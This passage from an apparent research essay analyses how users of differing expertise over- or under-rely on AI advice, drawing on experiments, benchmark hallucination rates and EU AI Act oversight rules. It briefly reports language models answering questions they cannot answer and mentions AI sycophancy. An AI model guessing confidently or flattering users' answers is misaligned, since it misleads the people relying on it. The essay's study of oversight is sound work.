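| Expert | 90% | 15% | 13.5 | 76.5 |

The share of right answers that users abandon falls with each step up in expertise, but the intermediate user still abandons the largest number. The novice abandons nearly all of their right answers but had few to begin with, while the expert had many and keeps most of them.

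When a task has only two possible answers, such as "melanoma" or "harmless mole", someone who knows nothing will be right half the time by guessing.

| User | Right alone | Right answers abandoned | Lost per 100 cases | Kept per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50% | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| Intermediate | 75% | 50% | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Expert | 95% | 15% | 14.3 | 80.8 |

The peak disappears in the second table, although each user abandons the same share of right answers as in the first. That share is 80% for the novice and 50% for the intermediate user, so the intermediate user loses more right answers only if their unaided accuracy is more than 1.6 times the novice's. It is 2.75 times the novice's in the first table and 1.5 times in the second.

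Suppose people doubt themselves about as often as they are wrong, so that someone who is right a share *u* of the time when working alone abandons a share 1 − *u* of those right answers. Losses are then roughly *u*(1 − *u*), which is greatest when *u* is 50%. If a task has many possible answers, unaided accuracy can range from almost zero to almost 100%, so losses rise and then fall as accuracy increases. Losses only fall when there are two possible answers, because random guessing already gives 50%.

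The mammography experiment may have produced a peak of this kind, since radiologists chose among several categories. The earlier estimates of their unaided accuracy and switching imply that for every 100 wrong AI suggestions, the novices gave up about 30 right answers, the middle group 32 and the most experienced 26. These figures are rough, and the differences could easily be due to chance. But the middle group could have lost the most right answers even though it was slightly less willing than the novices to follow the AI.

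### Three meanings of "misled"

The group that is "misled most" could be the one that defers to wrong advice most readily, gives up correct answers most often, or ends up wrong most often. In the example with many possible answers, the novice defers most readily and ends up wrong most often, but the intermediate user gives up correct answers most often.

The ear-infection experiment shows the same split in real data. Students deferred most and were wrong most often, but the most experienced doctors gave up the most correct answers per 100 cases. A researcher could therefore cite it as evidence either that experience protects people from wrong advice or that it exposes them to greater losses.

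The right measure depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to know how much harm the AI's errors do should count the answers that people would have got right without AI but got wrong with it. If it wants to know whose decisions most need checking, it should count all wrong final answers, including those that people would have got wrong without AI. Ten of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review took the traditional view of overreliance, which also counts those mistakes.

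The number of possible answers can change what a measure means. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave lay people science questions with two options and doctors diagnosis problems with four. In both tasks, they counted how often people who first disagreed with a wrong AI answer switched to it. With two options, anyone who disagrees with a wrong answer must be right, so every switch is harmful. With four, a doctor can disagree with the AI and also be wrong, so some switches only replace one mistake with another.

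### Knowing one's own accuracy

People with the same skill can also use advice differently because some judge their own skill more accurately. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 732 Americans, who looked at 160 photographs and estimated the probability that the person in each one was over 21. Half of the photographs showed people over 21, so this was in effect a two-choice task.

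The researchers randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI's estimates for half of the photographs. The AI did better than 94% of people working alone. The researchers measured calibration and ability (the share of answers on the right side of 50%) on the other 80 photographs, which everyone judged without AI. This avoided the problem of regression to the mean.

AI raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. The table shows the gains that Caplin and colleagues' regression implies for people one standard deviation above or below average in ability and calibration.

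| | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
| High ability | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

People with low ability gained more from AI advice, and at either level of ability, people who judged their own accuracy well (those with good calibration) gained more than those who didn't. Two results suggest that calibration wasn't just picking up differences in ability that the ability score missed. It didn't predict how well people did without AI, as a measure of ability should, and its link to gains remained when the researchers corrected for measurement error. But the researchers didn't change anyone's calibration, so some other trait, such as carefulness, could explain both good calibration and good use of advice.

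Most participants were overconfident, by 10.6 points on average. When the AI was right, more confident people gained less from it, by about 2.5 points for each standard deviation of confidence. This is further evidence that overconfidence leads people to reject good advice. When the AI was wrong, less confident people seemed to lose more, but that difference could be due to chance.

An online appendix also gives results by ability for right and wrong AI estimates. The shares in the last two columns below are calculated from Caplin and colleagues' regression and are net of changes in the opposite direction.

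| Ability | Points gained, AI right | Points lost, AI wrong | Mistakes corrected, AI right | Right answers lost, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.2 | 15.8 | 47% | 32% |
| Average | 13.6 | 17.4 | 45% | 33% |
| High | 10.9 | 19.1 | 43% | 34% |

People of low and high ability seem to have followed the AI to nearly the same extent. Those of low ability gained more from the AI's correct estimates mainly because they had more mistakes to correct. Those of high ability may have lost slightly more from its wrong estimates because they had more right answers to lose, though that difference was not significant. The average benefit can therefore vary clearly with ability even when deference to the AI barely does. The researchers fitted only straight lines, so these figures can't show whether people of middling ability behaved differently.

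Calibration can also hide or exaggerate differences between skill groups. In this experiment, less able people tended to be worse calibrated, which reduced their gains. The estimated effect of ability grew by more than a third once the researchers accounted for calibration. Martin, who also worked on the photograph experiment, found a similar shift among radiologists. In other samples, the least skilled may know their limits well. The novices in the mammography experiment, for example, had very little confidence in their own ratings. Two studies could therefore find different patterns because their novices differed in how well they knew their own limits.

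### Difficult cases and reliable AI

The difficulty of the cases also affects which users have the most right answers to lose. The table uses the same invented users and the task with many answers. The users still abandon 80%, 50% and 15% of their right answers when the AI is wrong, but the cases now vary in difficulty. Each entry shows, per 100 cases, how many right answers the user loses out of those they would have given alone.

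| Cases | Novice | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 4 of 5 | 10 of 20 | 11 of 75 |
| Medium | 16 of 20 | 27.5 of 55 | 13.5 of 90 |
| Easy | 48 of 60 | 45 of 90 | 15 of 98 |

The expert loses the most right answers on hard cases, the intermediate user on medium ones and the novice on easy ones. This could help explain why the most experienced doctors lost the most in the ear-infection experiment, where the photographs with wrong advice were unusually hard. It could also explain some of the harm to the best mammogram readers, which appeared only in difficult cancer cases.

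People probably abandon a larger share of their right answers when a case is hard. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. But those rounds always came last, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the adviser could have contributed.

Whether the AI's errors are real or planted also matters, because real errors tend to fall on cases that people find hard too. In the photograph experiment, people working alone were right on 70% of the photographs that the AI judged correctly, but on only 53% of those it got wrong. Experiments that use real errors therefore tend to test people on hard cases, where wrong advice may lower skilled people's accuracy more than novices'. Errors planted at random fall on cases of ordinary difficulty, which may make novices or intermediates look more vulnerable.

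The AI's accuracy also varied widely between experiments. Its advice was right about half the time in the aircraft experiment, on 70% of the test mammograms and on 86% of the eardrum photographs. People may check less when an AI is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

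Differences in how much users trust the AI could explain why the studies find different patterns. Srinivasan and Thomason told participants the right answer after each problem and asked how much they trusted the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers didn't assign these levels of trust, so other differences between the doctors could explain part of these gaps.

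A more accurate AI could change both which group is misled most and how often everyone is misled. Experts can notice some errors without feedback and become more cautious, while novices may see only a system that sounds right every time. If so, a long run of good advice would widen the gap between them. A more accurate AI would also give everyone fewer errors to follow. The intermediate in the first example would lose about 14 right answers per 100 cases with an AI that is wrong on half of them, but only 1.4 with one that is wrong on 5%, unless she also became much more trusting.

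### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out whether overreliance peaks at intermediate expertise, researchers would need to measure task skill and AI familiarity in the same people and count how often they switch from a correct answer to incorrect AI advice. The best task, such as identifying skin diseases, would have at least four possible answers and participants whose ability varies widely.

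Participants would first answer many cases without AI and rate their confidence in each answer. This would measure their skill and calibration on cases separate from those used to measure reliance. They would need many more cases than the five practice rounds in the aircraft experiment. For someone who is right 75% of the time, a score on five cases typically varies by about 19 percentage points due to chance, while a score on 80 cases varies by only about five.

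Researchers would need to test AI familiarity separately, using easier questions than those in Horowitz and Kahn's quiz so that the scores spread out. The comparison of cadets with the public could not separate familiarity from skill. Researchers could do this by recruiting people who have only one of the two, such as dermatologists who have never used AI and programmers who know nothing about skin disease.

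In the main part, participants would answer each case, see the AI's advice and answer again. The researchers would plant errors in the advice at random, with a different set for each participant, so that the errors didn't cluster in hard cases. The advice should be right often enough to be worth following, perhaps 75% of the time. A separate group would answer every case twice without advice, to show how often people change their answers anyway.

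Novices would need more cases than experts. Someone who is right on 20% of cases needs wrong advice on 50 cases to have about ten right answers that the advice could change, while someone who is right on 90% needs it on only 11. If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, it takes 200 cases to produce 50 errors. This is possible with quick judgments, since participants in the photograph experiment got through 160 in about 35 minutes. For slower tasks, researchers could include easier cases or recruit more novices.

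The experiment would also need enough people at both ends of each scale. Suppose the middle third of participants has a harmful switch rate ten percentage points above each of the other thirds, and individuals' measured rates have a standard deviation of 25 points. The researchers would need about 130 people in each third to have an 80% chance of detecting both the rise and the fall. A random sample of the public would contain too few experts, so they would have to recruit deliberately at every level. Past studies have often had far fewer people at each level. Of the 13 studies in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* that gave usable results for individual readers, many had only one reader at a given level of experience.

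The researchers could then plot switching, harmful switches and right answers lost against both skill and AI familiarity, and use Simonsohn's two-line test to look for peaks. Horowitz and Kahn's theory would gain strong support if the harmful switch rate rose and then fell with AI familiarity among equally skilled people. If only the switching rate peaked, people with moderate familiarity would be taking more advice without being more easily misled. If only right answers lost peaked when plotted against skill, the reason could be that intermediates have more right answers to lose than novices and defer to the AI more than experts do.

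Even a clear peak would not show that a little knowledge of AI causes overreliance, because people who choose to learn about AI may already trust it more. The researchers could test this by giving a short course on AI to a randomly chosen half of the people who know least about it, then comparing the two halves' harmful switch rates.

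## Designing AI advice for users of different skill

Designers of AI tools can aim for calibrated deference without knowing whether overreliance peaks among intermediates. Calibrated deference means following advice in the kinds of cases where the AI is more likely to be right than the user. Beginners should therefore usually defer more than experts, but nobody should defer equally in every kind of case. Researchers have tested several ways to help people do this, but few have compared users of different skill.

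### Why overall reliability isn't enough

The user who sorted 100 hotel reviews sorted 60 correctly on her own, and the AI sorted 80 correctly. When they disagreed, the AI was right 32 times and she was right 12 times, so if she has no other information about which of them is right, she should follow the AI every time.

But an AI's errors may cluster in one kind of case. Suppose 20 of the reviews are sarcastic, and the AI gets only 8 of those right, along with 72 of the other 80. Its overall accuracy is still 80%. The table shows how many reviews she and a more skilled user would each get right under three policies, assuming that sarcasm doesn't affect either user's accuracy without the AI.

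| Policy | User right on 60 alone | User right on 85 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Never follow the AI | 60 | 85 |
| Always follow the AI | 80 | 80 |
| Follow it except on sarcastic reviews | 84 | 89 |

The less skilled user gains a lot by always following the AI, but she does worse on the sarcastic reviews, getting 8 right instead of 12. If these reviews were patients, the same kind of patient would suffer each time. The more skilled user would do better by ignoring the AI than by always following it, and better still by following it selectively. Telling either user that the AI is 80% accurate wouldn't help them identify the 20 reviews where they should ignore it.

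### Declining to answer

If the AI gave no advice on sarcastic reviews, both users could follow all the advice they received and still get the results in the bottom row, even if neither could recognize sarcasm. Agarwal and colleagues found that uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate, which is another argument for withholding some advice.

When the AI should decline to give advice depends on the user. If it has a 60% chance of being right about a two-choice case, its advice would help someone who is guessing but could mislead someone who is right 75% of the time. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites earlier work in which tailoring abstention to a person's strengths made the advice more likely to improve on that person's first answer.

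The study's experiment tested whether people treat later advice differently after the AI declines to give any. Its 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, they answered, saw a message from the AI and could then change their answer. In one group, the AI gave no advice on two decisions, picked at random from the third to the sixth. The instructions had told this group that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help. The other group got advice every time.

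Both groups got advice on the last two decisions. Each decision had two good options, and the AI recommended one that the participant hadn't chosen. The table shows how often people switched to it.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between self-rated experts and the rest (p = 0.016), but the fall among the rest could be due to chance. When weighted by group size, the rise among self-rated experts and the fall among the rest cancel almost exactly, so anyone looking only at the average would conclude that abstention made no difference.

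Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice, without making them more interested in it than at the start. Before the first abstention, when their first answers were wrong, they accepted advice at similar rates from the abstaining AI (61%) and the other AI (57%). Afterwards, the rates were 67% and 41%.

The researchers attribute the 15-point rise in acceptance to mental effort, arguing that weighing constant recommendations tires people who trust their own judgment. Self-rated experts did report about 20% less mental effort with the abstaining AI, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 points of the rise.

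Another possible reason is that the other group got some pointless advice. In place of the two abstentions, the AI advised participants who had already chosen well to swap one good option for another. Self-rated experts may have concluded that its advice wasn't worth much. The researchers found no link between how often the AI disagreed with these participants and how much advice they later accepted, but the group was small.

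The experiment can't show how abstention affects overreliance because the advice was always good. Self-rated experts who stay receptive to good advice might also accept more bad advice. In practice, an AI would abstain when it was likely to be wrong rather than at random, so people would also see less bad advice.

### How often current models guess

Many language models still answer factual questions when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a firm that tests AI models, measures this with what it calls the hallucination rate:

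wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

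The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean half the model's answers are wrong. The table shows results for 100 benchmark questions. The Opus figures are calculated from its hallucination rate and its net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Right answers as a share of right and wrong |
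|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |

Opus gives about 7 more right answers than Carbon and about 12 more wrong ones. An expert who can spot most of the wrong answers might reasonably prefer Opus. A user who can't check the answers would pick up about 12 more false beliefs and about 7 more true ones. The questions are deliberately hard, so the models are probably right more often in everyday use.

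The rate can also change sharply between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, and it rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. People who have learned how far to trust one version may therefore trust the next too much or too little.

### Recommending an answer or raising an alert

An AI can recommend an answer or just alert the user that a decision needs care. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared these approaches with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including amateurs and 36 players with master titles. In some games, the software showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it marked the same kinds of moments as important without suggesting a move. Players also played some games without help.

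Recommended moves and alerts both improved play, and recommended moves helped most at the moment they appeared. But after receiving a recommended move, players made more mistakes and took longer on the following moves, which they played unaided. After an alert, they played the following moves better.

Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of recommended moves just from alerts that a position was critical. Weaker players got much less, presumably because an alert is little help if you can't find the right move.

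Weaker players may also struggle to benefit from the best move. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that the strongest move is chosen on the assumption that equally strong play will follow. For example, a beginner who follows advice to sacrifice a queen may lose if the sacrifice works only when five more exact moves follow. A weaker move that the beginner understands could be better advice.

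The chess experiment didn't test overreliance as such, because the software's moves were highly accurate. When an AI makes more mistakes, alerts should be safer than recommendations, because an alert doesn't supply a wrong answer to copy. Suppose a right recommendation improves a player's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and a wrong one reduces it by 15. A justified alert improves an expert's chance by 7 points and a novice's by 3, and a false alert reduces either player's chance by 1 point by wasting time. On these invented figures, alerts are better for experts if the AI is right less than about 82% of the time, and for novices if it is right less than about 67% of the time. If the AI's accuracy is between those thresholds, experts should get alerts and novices should get recommendations.

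One weakness of alerts is that people may become less careful when none appears, as mammogram readers may have done when the older detection software left a cancer unmarked.

### Tuning the AI's errors to the user

Designers can also choose which kind of mistake an AI tends to make. A program that looks for disease can flag anything slightly suspicious and raise false alarms, or flag only clear cases and miss some disease. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this choice on 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game where volunteers help Alzheimer's research by judging whether blood is flowing or stalled in the vessels of mouse brains.

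Players judged 20 practice and 40 test videos alone, then 40 practice and 40 test videos with a simulated AI's recommendation on the screen. They saw the right answers only in the practice rounds. Half of the vessels in each round were stalled. The researchers randomly assigned each player to one of three versions of the AI, all right on 75% of the videos.

| Version | Right on stalled vessels | Right on flowing vessels | "Stalled" advice that is right | "Flowing" advice that is right |
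|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Misses few stalls | 95% | 55% | 68% | 92% |
| Raises few false alarms | 55% | 95% | 92% | 68% |

Inkpen and colleagues then grouped players by their accuracy in the test round without AI.

| Skill group | Players | Practice alone | Test alone | Test with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Middle | 33 | 68% | 68% | 74% |
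| High | 9 | 83% | 88% | 88% |

Fifteen of the 16 low performers improved and none got worse, yet they would have reached 75% by copying the AI. Regression to the mean could have inflated their gain, because the researchers used the same test round to pick the group and to measure its improvement. But these players had done almost as badly in practice, so luck probably explains only about two points of their 16-point gain. The high performers had done worse in practice than in the first test, so a little good luck in that test may hide a small benefit from the AI.

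Results varied most in the middle group, where 20 players improved, 11 got worse and two stayed the same. The 11 declines don't necessarily mean this group is unusually easy to mislead, because scores on 40 videos vary a lot by chance. Roughly seven of the 33 would have seemed to get worse even if the AI had raised everyone's true accuracy by six points. The experiment also didn't record players' answers before they saw the advice, so it can't show how many right answers they abandoned.

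The kind of error the AI tended to make also seemed to matter most for the middle group. Average accuracy rose from 70% to 80% among the eight middle performers whose AI missed few stalls, but by only four points among those given each of the other versions. Inkpen and colleagues suggest that this version made up for the players' main weakness. Players working alone recognized 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones, so they needed help finding stalls and could reject some of the false alarms themselves.

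The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Eight people is a very small sample, and they were already slightly more accurate than the other middle performers before they had any help. The significant difference between versions in the middle group (p = 0.043) seems to be in average accuracy over both tests, not in how much people improved. Across all 58 players, the three versions did not differ significantly.

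The best choice also depends on how common each kind of case is. In the ordinary game, flowing vessels appear four times as often as stalled ones. With that mix, the version that misses few stalls would be right on only 63% of videos, and about two thirds of its "stalled" advice would be wrong. The version that raises few false alarms would be right on 87%. Similarly, a hospital that tuned its software on a test set with equal numbers of healthy and sick patients could end up with too many false alarms, and its staff might soon learn to ignore them.

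### Answering before seeing the advice

Making people record an answer before they see the AI's gives them a chance to think for themselves and lets the software track their accuracy. It can also guard against sycophancy.

Having users answer before they see the AI's advice doesn't prevent overreliance, since participants did this in many of the experiments that found overreliance. To measure how much it helps people of different skill, researchers would have to randomly assign participants within each skill group to answer before or after seeing the advice, and compare their accuracy when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

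Answering before seeing the advice may affect experts and novices differently. An expert's first answer usually contains useful information that the advice might otherwise displace. A novice's first answer may be a guess, which they could then be reluctant to give up. That reluctance might explain why underreliance was the more frequent mistake among Goddard's doctors and the people sorting hotel reviews, but neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately.

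### Adapting to the user or using one design

Novices and experts benefit from different help, so it makes sense to adapt the advice to each user, but it is hard to tell how skilled each user is. Suppose software gives alerts to people who are at least as accurate as an AI that is right 75% of the time, and recommendations to everyone else. If it tests people on 20 cases, someone whose true accuracy is 65% has about a one in four chance of getting 15 or more right and receiving alerts instead of recommendations. With 80 cases, the chance of reaching 75% falls to about 4%. But few people would sit through 80 test cases before using a new tool, and in many jobs the right answers aren't known until months later, if ever.

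Asking people how good they are is quicker but less reliable. The effect of abstention depended on how expert people believed they were, and the researchers found no sign that it depended on how accurate they were. If a tool withheld advice more often from self-described experts, it would also withhold it from overconfident novices. He and colleagues' results suggest that people who overestimate themselves already reject too many corrections, so losing more advice may harm them most.

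Srinivasan and Thomason adapted AI advice to users' trust in it instead of their skill, asking participants to rate their trust after each problem. The AI added reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance, both overreliance and underreliance, by up to 38%. Because trust can change from one case to the next, a tool that tracks it could respond when a run of good advice makes a skilled user careless. However, the researchers couldn't predict trust accurately from behavior alone, so such a tool would have to keep asking users how much they trust it.

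A single design for everyone avoids these problems but can help one group while hurting another. Srinivasan and Thomason found that forcing users to pause reduced overreliance but not underreliance. Pausing everyone would therefore slow down people who are too suspicious of the AI without helping them. Abstention may have a similar drawback, since it kept self-rated experts receptive to good advice but may have made other people slightly less receptive.

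It is probably safest to adapt the advice to the case before adapting it to the user. Developers can measure an AI's accuracy on each kind of case with thousands of examples, far more than they will ever have for one user. They can then make the AI decline to give advice, or warn the user, on the kinds of cases where it does worse than most of its users. Skilled users would benefit even if the software never identified them as skilled.

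Adapting advice to each user makes more sense where an employer already has good test scores. Without them, the default should depend on which misclassification does more harm. If the AI is as reliable as the chess software, treating an expert as a novice does little harm because she can ignore recommendations she doesn't need. A novice who gets only alerts, however, may not know what to do with them. If the AI is often wrong, recommendations become the riskier default for both.

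## Choosing and testing the people who oversee AI

However well designers present AI advice, people will still have to catch some of its errors. Laws and military commitments therefore call for trained or competent overseers, but the main ones don't specify how skilled these people must be or how to check. Testing reviewers on planted errors would measure their ability to catch mistakes more directly than their job titles or self-reported knowledge of AI. The test must also include plenty of correct advice, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would score well.

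### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets special rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and AI in some medical devices. *Article 14*, published on the European Commission's website, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Suppliers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

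According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organizations that use the systems have a matching duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Neither article defines competence or treats novices differently from experts. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, since a doctor could explain the bias perfectly and still abandon a correct diagnosis when the software disagrees.

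Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organization acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. Two reviewers help most if they make different mistakes. If each accepts 40% of false matches, both will accept 16% of them if their mistakes are unrelated, but as many as 40% if the same lookalikes fool them both.

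Neither the supplier's duty nor the user's applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The rules don't apply to systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for regulated products where other EU product laws protect people at least as well. That power doesn't cover Article 26, so the duty to appoint competent overseers would remain.

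The same regulation weakened a broader duty on AI literacy. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. They now have to support staff in developing AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. They must take account of people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training. This requirement comes closest to recognizing levels of expertise, but it sets no standard for any of them.

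Technical standards could fill the gap, but most don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025), no one has yet solved how to define effective oversight or how to establish when overseers recognize automation bias. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies assume that an organizational chart proves they have competent oversight.

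### Military commitments

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024. As Kahn and colleagues note in their study of West Point cadets, the declaration calls on states to train people who use or approve military AI so that they "sufficiently understand" its capabilities and limits and are less prone to automation bias. A UN draft on autonomous weapons, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would similarly have states train commanders and operators, and prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". Neither document's provision on automation bias distinguishes between levels of expertise.

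The UN draft's future is uncertain. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a UN conference in November failed to start treaty negotiations. The states agreed instead to work on an instrument, but left its content and legal status open. The Pathways to Action, a document from the February 2026 REAIM summit on military AI, is not binding. According to the newspaper Dawn, it stresses training for personnel who operate military AI, and 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it.

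Training could help, though the cadets' better results don't prove that it does. But training people only to be suspicious could be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues describe how the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Job titles, self-reported literacy and planted errors

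Choosing overseers by job title or years of practice takes little effort, and most of the clinical studies suggest it is better than choosing at random. But it can fail badly for a particular task. The most experienced doctors in the ear-infection experiment abandoned nearly half of their correct answers after receiving wrong advice, and the trained tutors were no better than novices at judging praise.

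Senior people who know a technology well can also become careless with it. In a brief on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues describe how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driving system in 2016. He later admitted becoming so comfortable with it that he missed exits while absorbed in emails or calls.

Self-reported AI literacy is a worse guide because it seems to predict people's behavior poorly. If Horowitz and Kahn are right that overreliance peaks at intermediate expertise, choosing overseers by questionnaire could even favor the people who rely on AI most, since they would outscore the more cautious beginners.

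The third option is to test people on planted errors. The organization takes cases with known answers, shows each reviewer AI advice that is wrong on some of them, and records the reviewer's answers before and after the advice. This measures the skill overseers need on the task they will oversee.

Testing people with planted errors takes work, because a score based on only a handful of errors depends heavily on luck. With 40 planted errors, the score would typically be off by about 8 percentage points. An AI that is right 95% of the time would take about 800 cases to make 40 errors on its own, so it makes sense to plant them. People who know they are being tested may be unusually careful. Hiding the planted errors among real cases can avoid this, but the organization must then remove them before anyone acts on them.

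### A stress test for people

Liu (2026) proposes a test of this third kind in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. It measures how much of their performance people keep when AI advice becomes unreliable. Liu tried the measures on data from five earlier experiments with 1,074 participants.

In two of the experiments, people made 24 judgments with AI advice that was wrong on five. The accuracy figures below cover only those five judgments. One experiment involved nonexperts judging art, and the other involved people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology.

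| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 244 | 223 |
| Accuracy before misleading advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy after misleading advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 67% | 85% |
| Relative AI reliance | 31% | 10% |

Both groups started at about the same level, but the art judges lost 17 percentage points and the dermatology group lost seven. The tasks were different, so this isn't a clean comparison of novices with experts. The dermatology group also had a serious weakness, shown in the last row: when its members were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted only about one correction in ten.

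A third experiment tested how people respond when an AI's advice gets worse. One hundred people chose moves in 30 chess problems. For one group, the advice was right 80% of the time for the first 20 problems and 20% of the time for the last ten. Just before the change, these participants chose a good move 69.6% of the time. In the next five problems, this fell to 20.8%, about what they would have scored by copying the AI. In the last five, it rose to 32.8%.

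On Liu's main measure, which divides each later score by the earlier one, the group kept 30% of its former performance at first and 47% later. Only about four of the 48 people whose earlier play was good enough to analyze individually got back to 90% of their own starting level. Their unaided first answers showed no comparable drop, so the problems hadn't simply become harder. Ten problems gave people little time to adapt, but the result suggests that the first cases after an AI system changes deserve extra checking.

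The first answers, given before any advice, also matter for comparing reviewers. In a fourth experiment, 258 people planned trips of varying complexity. Accuracy under misleading advice ranged from 21% to 72% across the six versions of the task, but the accuracy of people's first answers had varied almost as much. Misleading advice lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on average, so the wide range doesn't show that some versions made people far more gullible. A hospital that looked only at final accuracy could similarly mistake the doctor with the hardest patients for the one most easily misled.

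The fifth experiment, by He and colleagues, used logic problems. Among people who had misjudged their own scores, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14 problems after the tutorial, though regression to the mean could explain some of this. Liu found no detectable effect on accuracy when the AI was wrong (estimated change −1.4 points, 95% interval −8.9 to 6.0). Teaching reviewers to know their limits may therefore not be enough to make them catch more errors.

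### Why resisting bad advice isn't enough

In the art experiment, people who did better when the AI's advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42), probably because they differed in how willing they were to follow advice in general. The correlation was weaker in the dermatology experiment, perhaps because participants took so little advice that they couldn't differ as much in how often they followed it.

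The table shows how this could distort a test, using three hypothetical reviewers who would each be right half the time without advice. Each receives correct advice on 19 cases and wrong advice on five, as in the art experiment.

| Reviewer | Right answers, good advice | Right answers, bad advice | Total out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting: follows 60% of contrary advice | 15.2 | 1.0 | 16.2 |
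| Skeptical: follows 20% of contrary advice | 11.4 | 2.0 | 13.4 |
| Selective: follows 60% when right, 20% when wrong | 15.2 | 2.0 | 17.2 |

On a test that counted only the planted errors, the skeptical reviewer would score the same as the selective one and well above the trusting one. Yet the skeptical reviewer gets the fewest answers right overall. Compared with the trusting reviewer, she gets one more answer right when the advice is bad and 3.8 fewer when it is good. She is the better choice only if following a wrong recommendation does more than 3.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

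Tests usually contain more AI errors than real work does, so the organization should weight the two scores by the AI's real error rate. If the AI is wrong on only 5% of real cases, the skeptical reviewer is the better choice only when following bad advice does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. That could be true of a missed cancer but is unlikely to be true of a misfiled invoice.

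### Where to spend a fixed number of second reviews

Organizations can also use test results to decide whose work needs a second look. The value of a review depends not only on how often AI misleads the person, but also on how much harm the errors would do and how likely the second reviewer is to fix them.

Suppose a clinic handles 1,000 cases a week and can give 300 of them a second review. Its AI is wrong on 10% of cases, and its novices, intermediates and experts abandon the same shares of their right answers as their counterparts in the earlier invented examples. The experts see the patients for whom a mistake would be most serious.

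| | Novices | Intermediates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned when the AI is wrong | 80% | 50% | 15% |
| Cases a week | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Wrong final decisions per 100 cases | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Errors that a second reviewer corrects | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Cost of one error | $100 | $300 | $1,000 |
| Average saving per review | $7.20 | $12.00 | $6.00 |

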